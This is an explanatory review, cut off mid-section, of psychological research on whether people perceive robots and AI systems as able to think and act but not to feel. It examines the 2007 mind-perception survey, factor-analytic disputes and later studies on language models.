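# Do people see machines as able to act but unable to feel? Agency, patiency and the evidence on how they are related

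## What do agency and patiency mean?

Mind perception is the judgement that another being has mental capacities, whether or not it really has them. People make such judgements about each other, animals and machines. Psychologists often sort the capacities into two groups, those for thinking and acting (agency) and those for feeling (patiency). For example, the maker of a robot that carries parcels around a hospital could say that it works out its own routes, remembers which wards are busy and waits its turn at the lift, but feels nothing, even when a trolley runs into it. This describes a robot with agency but no patiency. The maker could instead describe the same robot as having patiency but no agency, saying that it hurts when the trolley hits it and is frightened of the lift, but cannot plan a route and just rolls wherever someone pushes it.

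In this research, agency is the perceived capacity to think, plan, remember and control oneself, and patiency is the perceived capacity to feel things such as pain, pleasure or fear. The two-part scheme comes mainly from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), in which internet volunteers compared thirteen characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a sociable robot. The paper calls patiency "experience", as do many later papers.

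Agency and patiency each have a moral counterpart. A being has moral agency if people think it can do right or wrong, and so can be blamed. It has moral patiency if people think others can wrong it, and so owe it concern. The 2007 survey included questions that roughly correspond to all four ideas.

| Term | What people judge | A question adapted from Gray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Can it think, plan, remember and control itself? | Which character is more capable of remembering things? |
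| Patiency | Can it feel? | Which character is more capable of feeling afraid? |
| Moral agency | Can it do right or wrong? | If both had caused a person's death, which would deserve punishment more? |
| Moral patiency | Can others wrong it? | If you had to harm one of them, which would it pain you more to harm? |

The survey grouped understanding how others feel with agency, though a newcomer might expect it to fall under patiency. Noticing that someone is afraid therefore counts as agency, while being afraid counts as patiency.

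The moral pair is easy to confuse with the mental pair, because something that can plan seems open to blame, and something that can feel pain seems open to being wronged. Gray and colleagues found that judgements about punishment were mostly related to agency, and reluctance to harm mostly to patiency. This was an empirical finding about their respondents, and it could have been different. If "agency" simply meant being open to blame, its link to punishment would be true by definition.

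The pairs can also be separated in everyday cases. Theriault and Young, in *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology*, borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess computer. A player has to credit the machine with goals in order to play against it, yet a bored owner could take it apart and turn it into a toaster without qualms. They also discuss a man whom others have declared insane. People stop holding him accountable, but they would not excuse themselves for treating him badly. Jackson and Williams, in *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, give the example of driverless cars. They say people debate whether such a car should hit a school bus or sacrifice its own passenger, and blame it when it breaks a norm, although it has no social life. Their evidence is public debate rather than ratings, so it is suggestive at best.

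Questionnaires do not perfectly separate the concepts in these pairs. One of the seven capacities that Gray and colleagues counted under agency is morality, which they described as telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing. A high agency score on their measure therefore includes a little moral agency, which may explain some of its link with punishment. The harm question has a different weakness, because a sentimental owner might find it painful to wreck an old car without thinking that anyone can wrong a car.

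There is also a theoretical reason to distinguish moral roles from mental capacities. *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (Banks, 2021) draws on moral typecasting theory, which holds that the more one party to a single act looks like the doer, the more the other looks like the one who benefits or suffers. Mental capacities need not trade off in this way, since an ordinary adult seems able both to plan and to suffer.

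### Three readings of one question

The statement that people can attribute high agency and low patiency to a machine can mean at least three things, and evidence for one meaning may not support the others.

Read most plainly, the claim is that people rate machines high on agency and low on patiency. A researcher can check this by asking a large group to rate a robot on planning and on pain, then looking at the two averages. What counts as "high" still depends on the comparison. Respondents in the 2007 survey always judged one character against another, so a robot's score depended partly on which other characters were included. A scale from "not at all" to "very much" measures something slightly different.

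The statement can also be about cause, meaning that people could change one rating without changing the other. This is harder to show, because two ratings can differ and still influence each other. People might rate the hospital robot high on planning and low on feeling, but decide that it must be cleverer than they had thought if they learned that it feels pain. A correlation between the ratings would not settle the question either, because a robot's face might raise both without either judgement influencing the other.

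The statement can also mean that this view is justified, and that a thing really could be an agent, perhaps even a moral agent, without feeling anything. Banks similarly distinguishes whether a robot can or should be a moral patient from whether people perceive it as one. Surveys and experiments can provide evidence about levels and causes, but they cannot show that the respondents were right, which is a question for philosophy.

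### Could a moral agent feel nothing?

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that a system can be a moral agent without free will, feelings or other mental states. Their definition depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to describe a system. A programmer may describe software by its code, and a customer only by what it does. At a given level, a system is an agent if it responds to stimuli by changing its state, can also change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can be good or evil. Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on the observable features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it.

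Floridi and Sanders accept the objection that nobody could hold an artificial agent responsible, so they separate accountability from responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). They compare artificial agents to search-and-rescue dogs. A dog can save a life or damage property, and people correct or punish it, but they do not generally hold it morally responsible. People could likewise modify or delete a program that behaves badly, even when it is too complex for anyone to divide the blame among its designers. Floridi and Sanders also count artificial agents as moral patients, in the thin sense that others can act on them for good or evil.

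Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, takes the opposite view, that moral agency requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. A moral zombie would behave exactly as people do, giving to charity and betraying friends, but would have no feelings. Véliz argues that such a creature could not be a moral agent and that algorithms are a partial version of it. On this account, a moral agent has to be able to act because something matters to it, and nothing matters to a being that cannot feel. A robot that offers to carry someone's heavy groceries is, for Véliz, carrying out an instruction. The strain in the person's arms is not its reason for helping, because it has no idea what aching arms are like.

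Véliz argues against Floridi and Sanders that acting without outside help does not show agency, since tornadoes do that too. Véliz also argues that accountability cannot be separated from responsibility, because identifying someone as a moral agent already marks them as a proper target of praise or blame. A practical objection is that blaming the machine lets the people who built it avoid responsibility.

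Véliz's claim that one can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons, has dated, because people now argue with language models in plain English and often change what the models do. Véliz could reply that the argument is just one more input, and the central claim about feeling and mattering does not depend on this point. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, challenges that central claim. Semler regards Floridi and Sanders's criteria as a large revision of the ordinary idea of moral agency, and so adopts a stricter list: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Semler argues that a being could have all of these without consciousness. For instance, someone may want a marker to write on a whiteboard without there being anything it feels like to want it.

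This dispute is about moral agency and matters much less for agency in the mental sense. Even Véliz allows that a chess computer can "think" independently of human beings, though the word is in scare quotes. A person can therefore rate a machine high on planning and memory but low on pain without contradicting either side.

### How a two-by-two experiment works

To find out whether people's judgements of a machine's agency and patiency affect each other, researchers vary what they tell people about the machine and see which ratings change. The standard method is a two-by-two experiment, in which two descriptions are each either included or left out, and each of four groups gets a different combination.

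Suppose that 400 people each read one of four randomly assigned descriptions of the hospital robot. The description says either that the robot plans its own routes or that it cannot plan, and either that it feels pain or that it feels nothing. Everyone then rates the robot's agency from 0 to 10. Here are some invented averages.

| Average agency rating | Feels nothing | Feels pain |
|---|---|---|
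| Cannot plan | 3 | 4 |
| Plans | 6 | 7 |

A main effect is the average difference that one description makes across both versions of the other. Robots that can plan average 6.5 and those that cannot average 3.5, so planning has a main effect of 3 points on agency. This is expected, and mostly confirms that people took in what they read. The difference between the columns is more interesting because it is a cross-effect, meaning that a description of one capacity changed ratings of the other. Robots that feel pain average 5.5 and those that feel nothing average 4.5, so mentioning pain raised agency ratings by 1 point.

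An interaction occurs when the effect of one description depends on the other. The table has no interaction, because pain adds one point whether or not the robot can plan. If the robot with both capacities had averaged 6 instead of 7, pain would have added a point only for the robot that cannot plan. The average cross-effect would then have been half a point, although the effect was one point for one robot and zero for the other.

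Suppose the same people also rate patiency, and their ratings average 6 for the robots that feel pain and 2 for the robots that feel nothing, whether or not the robots can plan. Feeling then affects agency ratings, but planning does not affect patiency ratings. Lee and colleagues reported this one-way pattern in 2019, in the best-known experiment on the subject. In this invented example, the robot that plans and feels nothing scores 6 on agency and 2 on patiency. Those levels show that people evidently can see a robot as able to act but unable to feel, even though how much agency they see in it is caused in part by whether they think it feels.

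Because readers are assigned to descriptions at random, a difference between groups that is too large to be chance must come from the descriptions. It is less certain which part of the descriptions caused it. Experimenters control the text but not how readers interpret it. Banks reports that attempts to induce particular reactions by manipulating a robot's behaviour have proved unreliable, and that people's perceptions of the behaviour matter more than its form. A sentence about feeling can also imply some ability to think, since a robot that is frightened of the lift presumably knows what a lift is.

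How large a one-point gap is depends on how much people's ratings vary. Cohen's d takes this into account by dividing the difference between two group means by the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread. If ratings within each of the four groups have a standard deviation of 2, the cross-effect on agency has a d of 0.5 and the effect of planning has a d of 1.5. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that about 69% of the higher group score above the lower group's average.

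Partial eta squared, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of variance tied to one factor after setting aside the effects of the other factors. Variance is the standard deviation squared, so the variance within groups is 4. Mentioning pain moves ratings half a point either side of the overall average, which adds 0.25 and gives a partial eta squared of 0.25 / (0.25 + 4), or about 0.06. Planning moves ratings 1.5 points either side, which adds 2.25 and gives 2.25 / (2.25 + 4), or 0.36. If the sum for pain included the variance due to planning, pain's share would drop from 0.06 to 0.04. Because of the squaring, an effect three times as large in points is about six times as large on this measure. The measure also has no sign, so a value of 0.06 could mean that pain raises agency or lowers it, and the averages are needed to tell which.

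## What did the first survey of mind perception find about robots?

In the 2007 survey, Gray and colleagues asked people to compare thirteen characters, without experimentally changing anything about them. Visitors to a website saw photographs and short descriptions of the characters, then picked one of 24 surveys. Eighteen surveys each covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans. The other six asked for a personal judgement, such as which character the visitor liked more. Every survey went through all 78 possible pairs of characters. For each pair, respondents marked a five-point scale from "much more this one" under one picture, through "both equally", to "much more this one" under the other.

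Gray and colleagues report that people started roughly 3,400 surveys and finished 2,399, or about 100 for each of the 24 questions. The finished surveys came from 2,040 people, who could each complete more than one. The respondents were 30 years old on average, 64% were female and 70% were Christian, which matters because one of the characters was God. The others were a fetus, an infant, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, the respondent, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman and a robot called Kismet.

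Respondents read that Kismet, one of a new class of "sociable" robots, picks up social signals by sight and sound and sends its own through its gaze, facial expression, posture and "vocal babbles". They read nothing about whether it could plan, remember or feel pain. But communication is one of the seven agency capacities, and picking up social signals is close to another, understanding how others feel. Some of the agency that people saw in Kismet may therefore have come directly from its description, whereas the frog's description was mostly about ponds.

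### Where Kismet came out

The analysis gave each character one score for agency and one for patiency. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Kismet scored between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl for agency on the original chart, and about the same as the dead woman for patiency. Harvard University's news story about the survey, *What does it mean to have a mind?*, gives the rough positions of most of the other characters.

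| Character | Agency | Patiency |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, including the respondent | High | High |
| God | High | Low |
| Kismet | Moderate | Very low |
| Infant | Low | High |
| Fetus, man in a vegetative state | Low | Middling |
| Dead woman | Very low | Very low |

God was the clear case of high agency with little patiency. People thought Kismet, like God, could feel very little, but they thought it could do much less than God. The survey therefore supports only a weak version of the idea that people see robots as able to act but unable to feel. Researchers still start from this result. For example, *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) adopts the two-part scheme and gives the robot as its example of moderate agency and low patiency.

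"Unable to feel" is a little too strong, because all the scores are relative. Respondents could rate Kismet as feeling less than a frog, but they could not say that it feels nothing at all. Its closeness to the dead woman does not show that they thought it felt nothing, since the instructions asked people to draw on their own beliefs about the dead, and some people believe that the dead live on.

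Republicans saw less agency in Kismet than Democrats did. This is weak evidence of a political difference, because Gray and colleagues tested 234 such group differences. Twenty-three were statistically significant, but about 12 would be expected by chance alone at the usual 5% threshold.

The personal judgements show how these scores relate to morality. Across the thirteen characters, deserving punishment for causing a death had a correlation of 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with patiency, while reluctance to harm a character had a correlation of 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with patiency. Both differences were statistically significant. This pattern suggests that people would blame a robot like Kismet to some extent and would not be very reluctant to harm it, though Gray and colleagues did not publish the robot's own scores on these judgements. The other four judgements (liking a character, wanting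 to save it, wanting to make it happy and thinking it has a soul) were related to both dimensions, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.72.

With only thirteen data points, the two low correlations (0.22 and 0.26) are compatible with true values anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. They don't show that perceived feeling is unrelated to blame, or that perceived intelligence is unrelated to reluctance to harm.

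### How eighteen capacities became two scores

Gray and colleagues averaged the answers to each survey, which gave them a table of thirteen characters by eighteen capacities. Many of the columns were similar. For example, characters that ranked high on fear also tended to rank high on pain, so one combined score could replace both with little loss of information.

Principal components analysis finds combined scores of this sort. The first component is the weighted sum of the 18 capacities that captures as much as possible of the differences between characters. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Each capacity contributes one unit of variance, for a total of 18, and a component's eigenvalue is the number of units it captures. A common rule is to keep only components with eigenvalues above 1, since a component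 below that captures less variance than a single capacity contributes. Two components met this rule, with eigenvalues of 15.85 and 1.46.

These two components are like the axes of a map on which each capacity has a position. Researchers usually rotate the axes to make the map easier to read, which changes the capacities' coordinates but not their positions relative to each other. Gray and colleagues used varimax, a rotation designed to give each capacity a large coordinate on one axis and a small one on the other while keeping the axes at right angles. The rotated axes are the two factors, patiency and agency. The coordinates are called loadings, and each is the correlation between a capacity and a factor. Here are the loadings for eight of the eighteen capacities, from the paper's supplement.

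| Capacity | Loading on patiency | Loading on agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Fear | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Pain | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Consciousness | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Thought | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Planning | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Memory | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Self-control | 0.18 | 0.97 |

Hunger and self-control each load clearly on one factor, but the capacities in the middle load almost equally on both. Consciousness is classed as patiency because it loads 0.71 on that factor and 0.69 on agency, and thought is classed as agency by a similarly thin margin. Malle (2019) points out in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* that many capacities load highly on both factors. Malle also considers the agency group mixed, because memory, morality and recognising emotions are less obviously about acting than planning is.

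### What the 88% and the 8% measure

Gray and colleagues report that patiency accounted for 88% of the variance and agency for 8%. These percentages are the eigenvalues of the two components before rotation, 15.85 and 1.46, divided by 18, but the names "patiency" and "agency" belong to the factors after rotation. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2016), in *Varieties of experience*, took the percentages to mean that agency mattered little, remarking that patiency explained nearly all of the variance.

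The correct shares follow from the loadings in the supplement. A squared loading is the proportion of a capacity's variance associated with a factor, so a factor's total is the sum of its eighteen squared loadings. That total is about 8.7 units for patiency and about 8.6 for agency, or 48% of the variance each. Together the two factors capture about 17.3 units, the same as the two components did, because rotation only changes how the total is divided.

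Rotating the axes back by about 45 degrees recovers the original components. All eighteen capacities, from hunger to self-control, have loadings of about 0.8 or more on the first component, so it is close to a measure of how much mind a character has overall. It explained 88% of the variance. The second component, which explained only 8%, contrasts capacities such as hunger and fear with capacities such as self-control and memory. It reflects whether a character leans towards feeling or towards acting, and it accounts for most of the difference between God and the infant and most of Kismet's imbalance between agency and patiency.

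Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, repeated the survey with 248 new respondents and shorter descriptions. They found two dimensions very similar to the original ones, although pride, embarrassment, personality and rage moved from the patiency group to the agency group. Their dimensions explained 42% and 39% of the variance, which they contrast with the original 88% and 8%. The contrast is misleading because their percentages were calculated after rotation, and the original ones before it. After rotation, the original figures are 48% and 48%, so the two dimensions are about equally large in both surveys.

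### Why uncorrelated factors can go with a correlation of 0.90

Harvard University's news story describes the two dimensions as independent. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, who both worked on the survey, later used the same word in *Feeling robots and human zombies* (2012). The word fits if it means that a character can be high on one dimension and low on the other, as God and the infant were. But the survey cannot show that the two judgements are unrelated, because it used varimax rotation, which keeps the axes at right angles. The characters' agency and patiency scores would have had a correlation of zero whatever the respondents had answered. Malle analysed new ratings with an oblique rotation, which allows the dimensions to correlate, and found that some of them were moderately correlated.

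Researchers who build on the survey sometimes quote a very different result from it, a correlation between agency and patiency of r(11) = 0.90. Neither the 2007 article nor its supplement contains this number. Those who quote it also cite *Cruel nature* (Piazza, Landy and Goodwin, 2014), a paper on how people judge the moral standing of animals, which found that patiency and intelligence were highly correlated, contrary to earlier theory. The 11 in brackets is the degrees of freedom, which is two fewer than the number of data points, so the correlation must be across the thirteen characters. Whoever calculated it probably took a plain average of each character's ratings on the eleven patiency capacities, did the same for the seven agency capacities, and correlated the two sets of averages.

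The published loadings imply almost exactly this result. The estimated correlation between any two capacities is the product of their patiency loadings plus the product of their agency loadings. For pain and planning this gives 0.89 × 0.55 + 0.41 × 0.82, or about 0.83. So people usually thought that the characters better able to plan were also better able to feel pain, even though planning counts as agency and pain as patiency. The same calculation gives a correlation of 0.89 between the two plain averages, which weight every capacity equally.

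The correlations of zero and 0.90 thus describe the same data in two ways. The patiency and agency axes are 90 degrees apart on the map of capacities, but most capacities lie between the axes, and the average directions of the two groups are only about 27 degrees apart. A plain average of the agency capacities includes thought and communication, which also load heavily on patiency, so it rises and falls with the patiency average. The factor scores divide up this overlap so that no correlation remains.

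A correlation of 0.90 still allows people to see a machine as capable but unfeeling. Much of the correlation must come from the range of characters, which runs from a dead woman, with very little of either dimension, to adults with a lot of both. Kismet was an exception, with much lower patiency than its agency would predict. The correlation also can't show that believing a character can feel makes people think it more capable.

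### Thirteen averages and one robot

The large number of respondents made each average fairly precise, but the components analysis still had only thirteen rows of data, one for each character, to cover eighteen capacities. Weisman and colleagues object in *Varieties of experience* that the usual guidelines call for many more observations than variables. They add that the rows were not independent, because the scores came from comparisons between characters, so raising one character's score lowered another's. They would not expect such an analysis to find much more than one dimension.

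The second component looks fragile by one common test. Malle uses parallel analysis, which shuffles the data many times and keeps only the components larger than those in the shuffled versions. Thirteen characters allow at most twelve components, so after shuffling, the 18 units would be spread over twelve components, at an average of 1.5 each. The second largest would be well above that average, and so above the 1.46 that Gray and colleagues found. The test is harsh in this case, though, because the first component accounted for 15.85 units and the second for about two thirds of the remaining 2.15. The replication also makes it unlikely that the second dimension was a fluke of who answered in 2007, but it used the same thirteen characters, so it cannot show whether different characters would give the same result. Tzelios, Williams and Bliss-Moreau, in *Expanding the Mind Club*, make a similar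 criticism of most research in this area, and used 40 entities instead. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites studies that found one, two or three dimensions.

Another difficulty is that each survey dealt with only one capacity, so mostly different people compared the characters on pain and on planning. As Weisman and colleagues argue, two groups can rank the characters in a similar order without anyone thinking that the two capacities belong together. Averaging also hides disagreement. The fetus and the man in a vegetative state scored in the middle on patiency, which, according to Harvard University's story, suggests that people disagree about whether they can feel. Kismet's moderate agency score could likewise come from averaging the views of people who thought it quite clever and people who thought it a puppet.

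The survey's evidence about machines comes entirely from Kismet, a robot with a face that babbled at people. It included no industrial robots, computers or programs without a body, so it can't show whether people think of other robots the same way. The two dimensions come from differences between characters as unlike as God and a frog, so they may not describe how people think about a single robot. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, participants rated one robot on nearly the same list of capacities, and the first experiment produced three factors. When the researchers forced the ratings into two factors, thirteen capacities fell under patiency and only five under agency.

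## Are agency and patiency separate in people's minds?

Psychologists disagree about how many dimensions people use when they judge minds, and the number affects how we should expect people to judge a machine that acts but does not feel. The hospital robot, for example, remembers which wards are busy and plans its own routes. If people judge minds on a single dimension, from no mind to a fully developed one, those who rate the robot as good at planning should usually rate it as fairly good at feeling too. If they use two dimensions, agency and patiency, they can rate it high on one and low on the other. If they use three, "agency" is too broad a term, because it covers at least two groups of capacities. People might think that the robot has an excellent memory but no idea of right and wrong, and an average of those two ratings would describe neither accurately.

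### One dimension from forty entities

Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, asked psychology students in Sydney to rate 40 entities, including a rock, a virus, a whale, a murderer, God, Google and Siri. Every student rated every entity on every capacity from 1 to 7. In each of four studies, with 37 to 156 students, a single component explained between 80% and 85% of the variance. The team also resampled the students 500 times and applied nine statistical tests for the number of components. All nine tests indicated one component in two of the studies, and eight did in the other two.

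This result is closer to that of the 2007 survey than it looks, because the first component in that survey explained even more of the variance before rotation. The two teams disagree about whether the remaining variance justifies a separate dimension.

The number of capacities also matters. Three of the Sydney studies used only six: memory, self-control, morality and hunger, plus either pain and desire or fear and pleasure. With six capacities, a second component with the same share of the variance as in 2007 would have an eigenvalue of only 0.49, below the usual cut-off of 1, even if the students saw exactly the same two dimensions. In an earlier conference report, Tzelios and colleagues forced the ratings into two factors and got something like agency and patiency, but they judged the fit unsatisfactory, partly because the second factor's eigenvalue was below 1. The nine tests in the published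 article use other criteria, so this objection does not invalidate them, but the article concedes that more capacities might change the structure.

Even if agency and patiency do form a single dimension, there could be exceptions. Siri and Google were two of the 40 entries, so a component that fit people, animals and rocks well could fit them badly and still explain 80% of the variance. The Sydney studies are therefore good evidence that a large gap between acting and feeling is unusual among things in general, but weak evidence that people cannot see such a gap in a machine.

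### Body, heart and mind

Weisman and colleagues (2017) argued that the two dimensions describe how people compare beings, rather than how they think the parts of a mind fit together. They asked people to rate only one or two beings on 40 capacities, from 0 to 6, because someone rating a long list of capacities for one robot has to think about which of them go together.

They started with a beetle and a robot (a photograph of Sony's small humanoid Qrio) because they expected people to disagree about both. Most people would say a human adult has all 40 capacities, and if every rating is at the top of the scale, researchers can't tell which capacities belong together. If people who think a robot can feel pride also tend to think it can feel guilt, but are no more likely than others to think it can see, then pride and guilt belong together, separate from sight.

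In the first study, 405 American adults each rated either the beetle or the robot, and 406 more did the same in the second. In the third, 400 people rated both side by side. In the fourth, 431 people each rated one of 21 entities, ranging from a stapler to an adult. All four studies produced the same three factors, which Weisman and colleagues called body (hunger, pain, tiredness, fear), heart (embarrassment, pride, guilt, love) and mind (remembering, recognising someone, seeing, hearing).

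Neither agency nor patiency came out as a factor. Patiency was split, with pain loading on the body factor and pride on the heart factor. The seven capacities that made up agency in 2007 were also split across factors. Here are their loadings in the first study.

| Capacity | Body | Heart | Mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering things | −0.20 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Communicating with others | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
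| Working toward a goal | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Understanding how others are feeling | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Telling right from wrong | −0.04 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Exercising self-restraint | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Having thoughts | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

Memory, communication and goals belonged to the mind factor, while understanding feelings, morality and self-restraint belonged to the heart factor, together with guilt and pride. Free will and intentions, which were not on the 2007 list, loaded mainly on the body factor (0.71 and 0.54), alongside hunger. Weisman and colleagues suspect that the wording partly explains this. Philosophers may use "free will" to mean rational self-determination, but in everyday speech it may mean starting to move without being pushed, which a beetle can do. Similarly, "holding beliefs" belonged to the heart factor, perhaps because people took it to mean having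 convictions.

Respondents thought the robot quite capable of seeing things and sensing temperatures, but not of having free will or telling right from wrong. Weisman and colleagues take this as a problem for both halves of the usual description, since people granted the robot some experience and denied it some agency. ​

The denial of agency is the more serious problem, because seeing is experience only in a broad sense. A camera can detect a trolley without feeling anything, so people who believe a robot can see may still think it feels no pain, pleasure or fear.

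The three-part result has its own weakness, because the first three studies pooled the ratings of the beetle and the robot. Doing computations had a loading of −0.73 on the body factor, presumably because people think that beetles get hungry and robots compute, not because they think that hunger prevents computation. Weisman and colleagues had planned to analyse the beetle and the robot separately, but dropped the plan because a separate analysis can only detect capacities that people disagree about. When they ran it anyway, the most reliable result was a distinction between emotion and perception. The separate body factor may therefore depend partly on having an animal in the data, while the distinction between a robot's emotions and its perceptions does not.

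### Two kinds of agency

Malle also found three dimensions, using a different list of capacities. In the first of several studies, 148 American undergraduates each rated one of 16 agents on 28 capacities. The agents included a rabbit, a city council, a large company and "the most advanced robot in 2050". Malle named the dimensions Affect (hunger, pain, anger, joy), Moral and Mental Regulation (values, obligations, deliberating, choosing) and Reality Interaction (perceiving, knowing, remembering, communicating).

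Affect is close to patiency, and the other two dimensions each cover part of agency. With an oblique rotation, Affect correlated at only 0.21 with Moral and Mental Regulation (about 4% shared variance) and 0.18 with Reality Interaction (about 3%). How much a student thought an agent could feel therefore only weakly predicted how well they thought it could deliberate or remember. The two agency dimensions were more strongly correlated with each other, at 0.42, but still shared only about 18% of their variance.

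The same three dimensions appeared when 415 people rated an adult, a two-year-old, a cat or a home care robot on 54 capacities. They did not always appear when Malle asked which capacities people would like a robot to have. In the last study, the answers were easiest to interpret with five dimensions, which separated positive feelings from negative ones and moral capacities from social ones.

Malle agrees with Weisman and colleagues that memory and communication belong in one group and morality in another. But Malle's students grouped planning with morality, whereas "working toward a goal" went with memory in Weisman and colleagues' studies. The wording may explain this difference, since a robot vacuum cleaner works toward a goal that somebody gave it, while planning may suggest weighing up what to do.

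### Comparing beings or comparing raters

The number of dimensions depends heavily on which beings people are asked to rate. Suppose the average ratings for agency and patiency are 0 and 0 for a rock, 3 and 5 for a dog, and 6 and 6 for an adult. The correlation between the two is 0.93, and one dimension describes all three beings well. Adding a robot with ratings of 5 and 1 cuts the correlation to 0.60, even though the other ratings stay the same. Malle's low correlations may be partly due to the inclusion of the city council, the company and the robot, which can all plausibly make decisions without feeling anything.

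The interpretation of a correlation between agency and patiency also depends on whether the analysis compares beings or individual raters. If a hundred people rate only the robot, differences between beings, such as a rock and an adult, no longer affect the correlation. It then shows whether people who think the robot is cleverer also think it feels more. This comes closer to testing whether one judgement influences the other, but a correlation alone can't establish that it does.

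Both influences show up in real data. Weisman and colleagues reported in 2016 that the first factor, before rotation, accounted for 46% of the variance when people rated a beetle or a robot, and 63% when they rated one of 21 entities. In the Sydney studies, which averaged the ratings over students before analysing them, the first factor accounted for at least 80%.

A longer list of capacities does not by itself produce a third dimension. Weisman and colleagues used their 40 capacities in the 2007 design, with 549 new respondents, and again found two dimensions resembling agency and patiency. They conclude that the design explains the different results. Tzelios and colleagues varied the question order, so that students rated either one entity or one capacity at a time, and still found one dimension. Averaging, rather than question order, is therefore probably the main reason. A direct test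 would analyse a single set of ratings with and without averaging.

### Evidence from other countries

Most of this evidence comes from Americans. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016) worked in Japan for *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*. They avoided questions about capacities such as hunger, reasoning that people can see a mind in a robot without thinking it gets hungry. Instead, they had people rate each character on scales between pairs of opposite words. The ratings produced two dimensions: emotion, which they matched to patiency, and intelligence, which they matched to agency.

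The three-part structure is less consistent across countries. Tzelios and colleagues report that it fitted ratings of 23 capacities better in the United States than in other countries. However, *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* cites evidence that people in diverse cultures distinguish bodily sensation from cognition. In that paper's own studies, American adults judged the minds of infants and children, and emotion split into social connection and negative affect, a division with no clear precedent in earlier work. How people group emotions thus seems to depend on who is answering and what they are judging, while the distinction between thinking and bodily feeling is more consistent. That distinction matters most for a machine that seems able to think but not to feel pain.

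### Language models

Two studies since 2024 have asked Americans about language models. Everyone in each study rated the same target, so the dimensions could not have come from differences between beings. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had 410 adults rate ChatGPT on 20 capacities, from 1 to 100. The ratings formed two components, intelligence and experience, which averaged 59 and 12. The team had chosen ten capacities to represent each dimension, and none concerned morality or self-control. The study confirms that people separate thinking from feeling when they rate ChatGPT, but it could not have shown agency splitting in the way Malle describes.

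In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a broader list of 40 capacities, mostly taken from Weisman and colleagues. In November 2024, 470 adults with little technical knowledge rated how capable language models were of each, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). Most had first watched a short video about the models. The capacities formed three groups, which the team informally called cognitive (average rating 4.60), emotional (1.75) and physiological (1.12).

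The label "emotional" is misleading, because that group included having free will, thoughts, intentions and beliefs, and being self-aware. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues asked 604 new people to rate language models on these five capacities and five from the cognitive group: reasoning, doing computations, knowing things, remembering things and having intelligence. The cognitive five averaged 5.22 and the other five 2.19, although neither set included pain, pleasure or any other emotion. Ratings may have differed within each set, but the gap between the averages is hard to reconcile with a single judgement of agency.

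An experiment with a robot supports the same conclusion. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, the three factors in the first experiment were experience, agency, and "emotion understanding and morality". The third consists of capacities that were part of agency in the 2007 survey.

Many researchers still use one agency score. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, for example, reports average scores for AI in general of 4.24 out of 7 for agency and 2.31 for patiency. The two scores predicted different judgments of a chatbot companion. People who saw more agency in AI thought the chatbot had more potential to inspire or improve them, while people who saw more patiency thought it had more potential for a feeling of closeness and being in step. This supports treating agency and patiency as separate, but it does not show that agency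 is a single thing.

### Which part of agency people grant

People readily attribute to machines the part of agency that involves taking in, storing and using information, such as remembering, knowing, computing and reasoning. They mostly don't attribute to them the part that involves choosing their own aims or being responsible for their actions, such as free will, intentions and telling right from wrong. The evidence on morality is more limited than the evidence on memory, because it comes mainly from people's judgments of the humanoid robot that Weisman and colleagues showed them in 2015 and 2016. Planning is a borderline case, because Colombatto and colleagues counted it as intelligence while Malle's students grouped it with morality.

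An overall agency score therefore depends on which capacities the questions cover. Suppose people rate the hospital robot 6 out of 7 for memory, communication and planning, and 2 out of 7 for thought, self-control, morality and understanding feelings. Its average across all seven is 3.7, which looks like moderate agency. A researcher who asked the same people about only the first three would report a score of 6. If they also rated the robot's patiency at 1, the gap between agency and patiency would be 2.7 points on the longer questionnaire and 5 on the shorter one.

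## How do people rate today's robots and AI systems?

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* has the widest comparison of real systems. It appeared in April 2025, so its ratings date from then or earlier. The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. After they removed those who failed an attention check, 975 participants remained.

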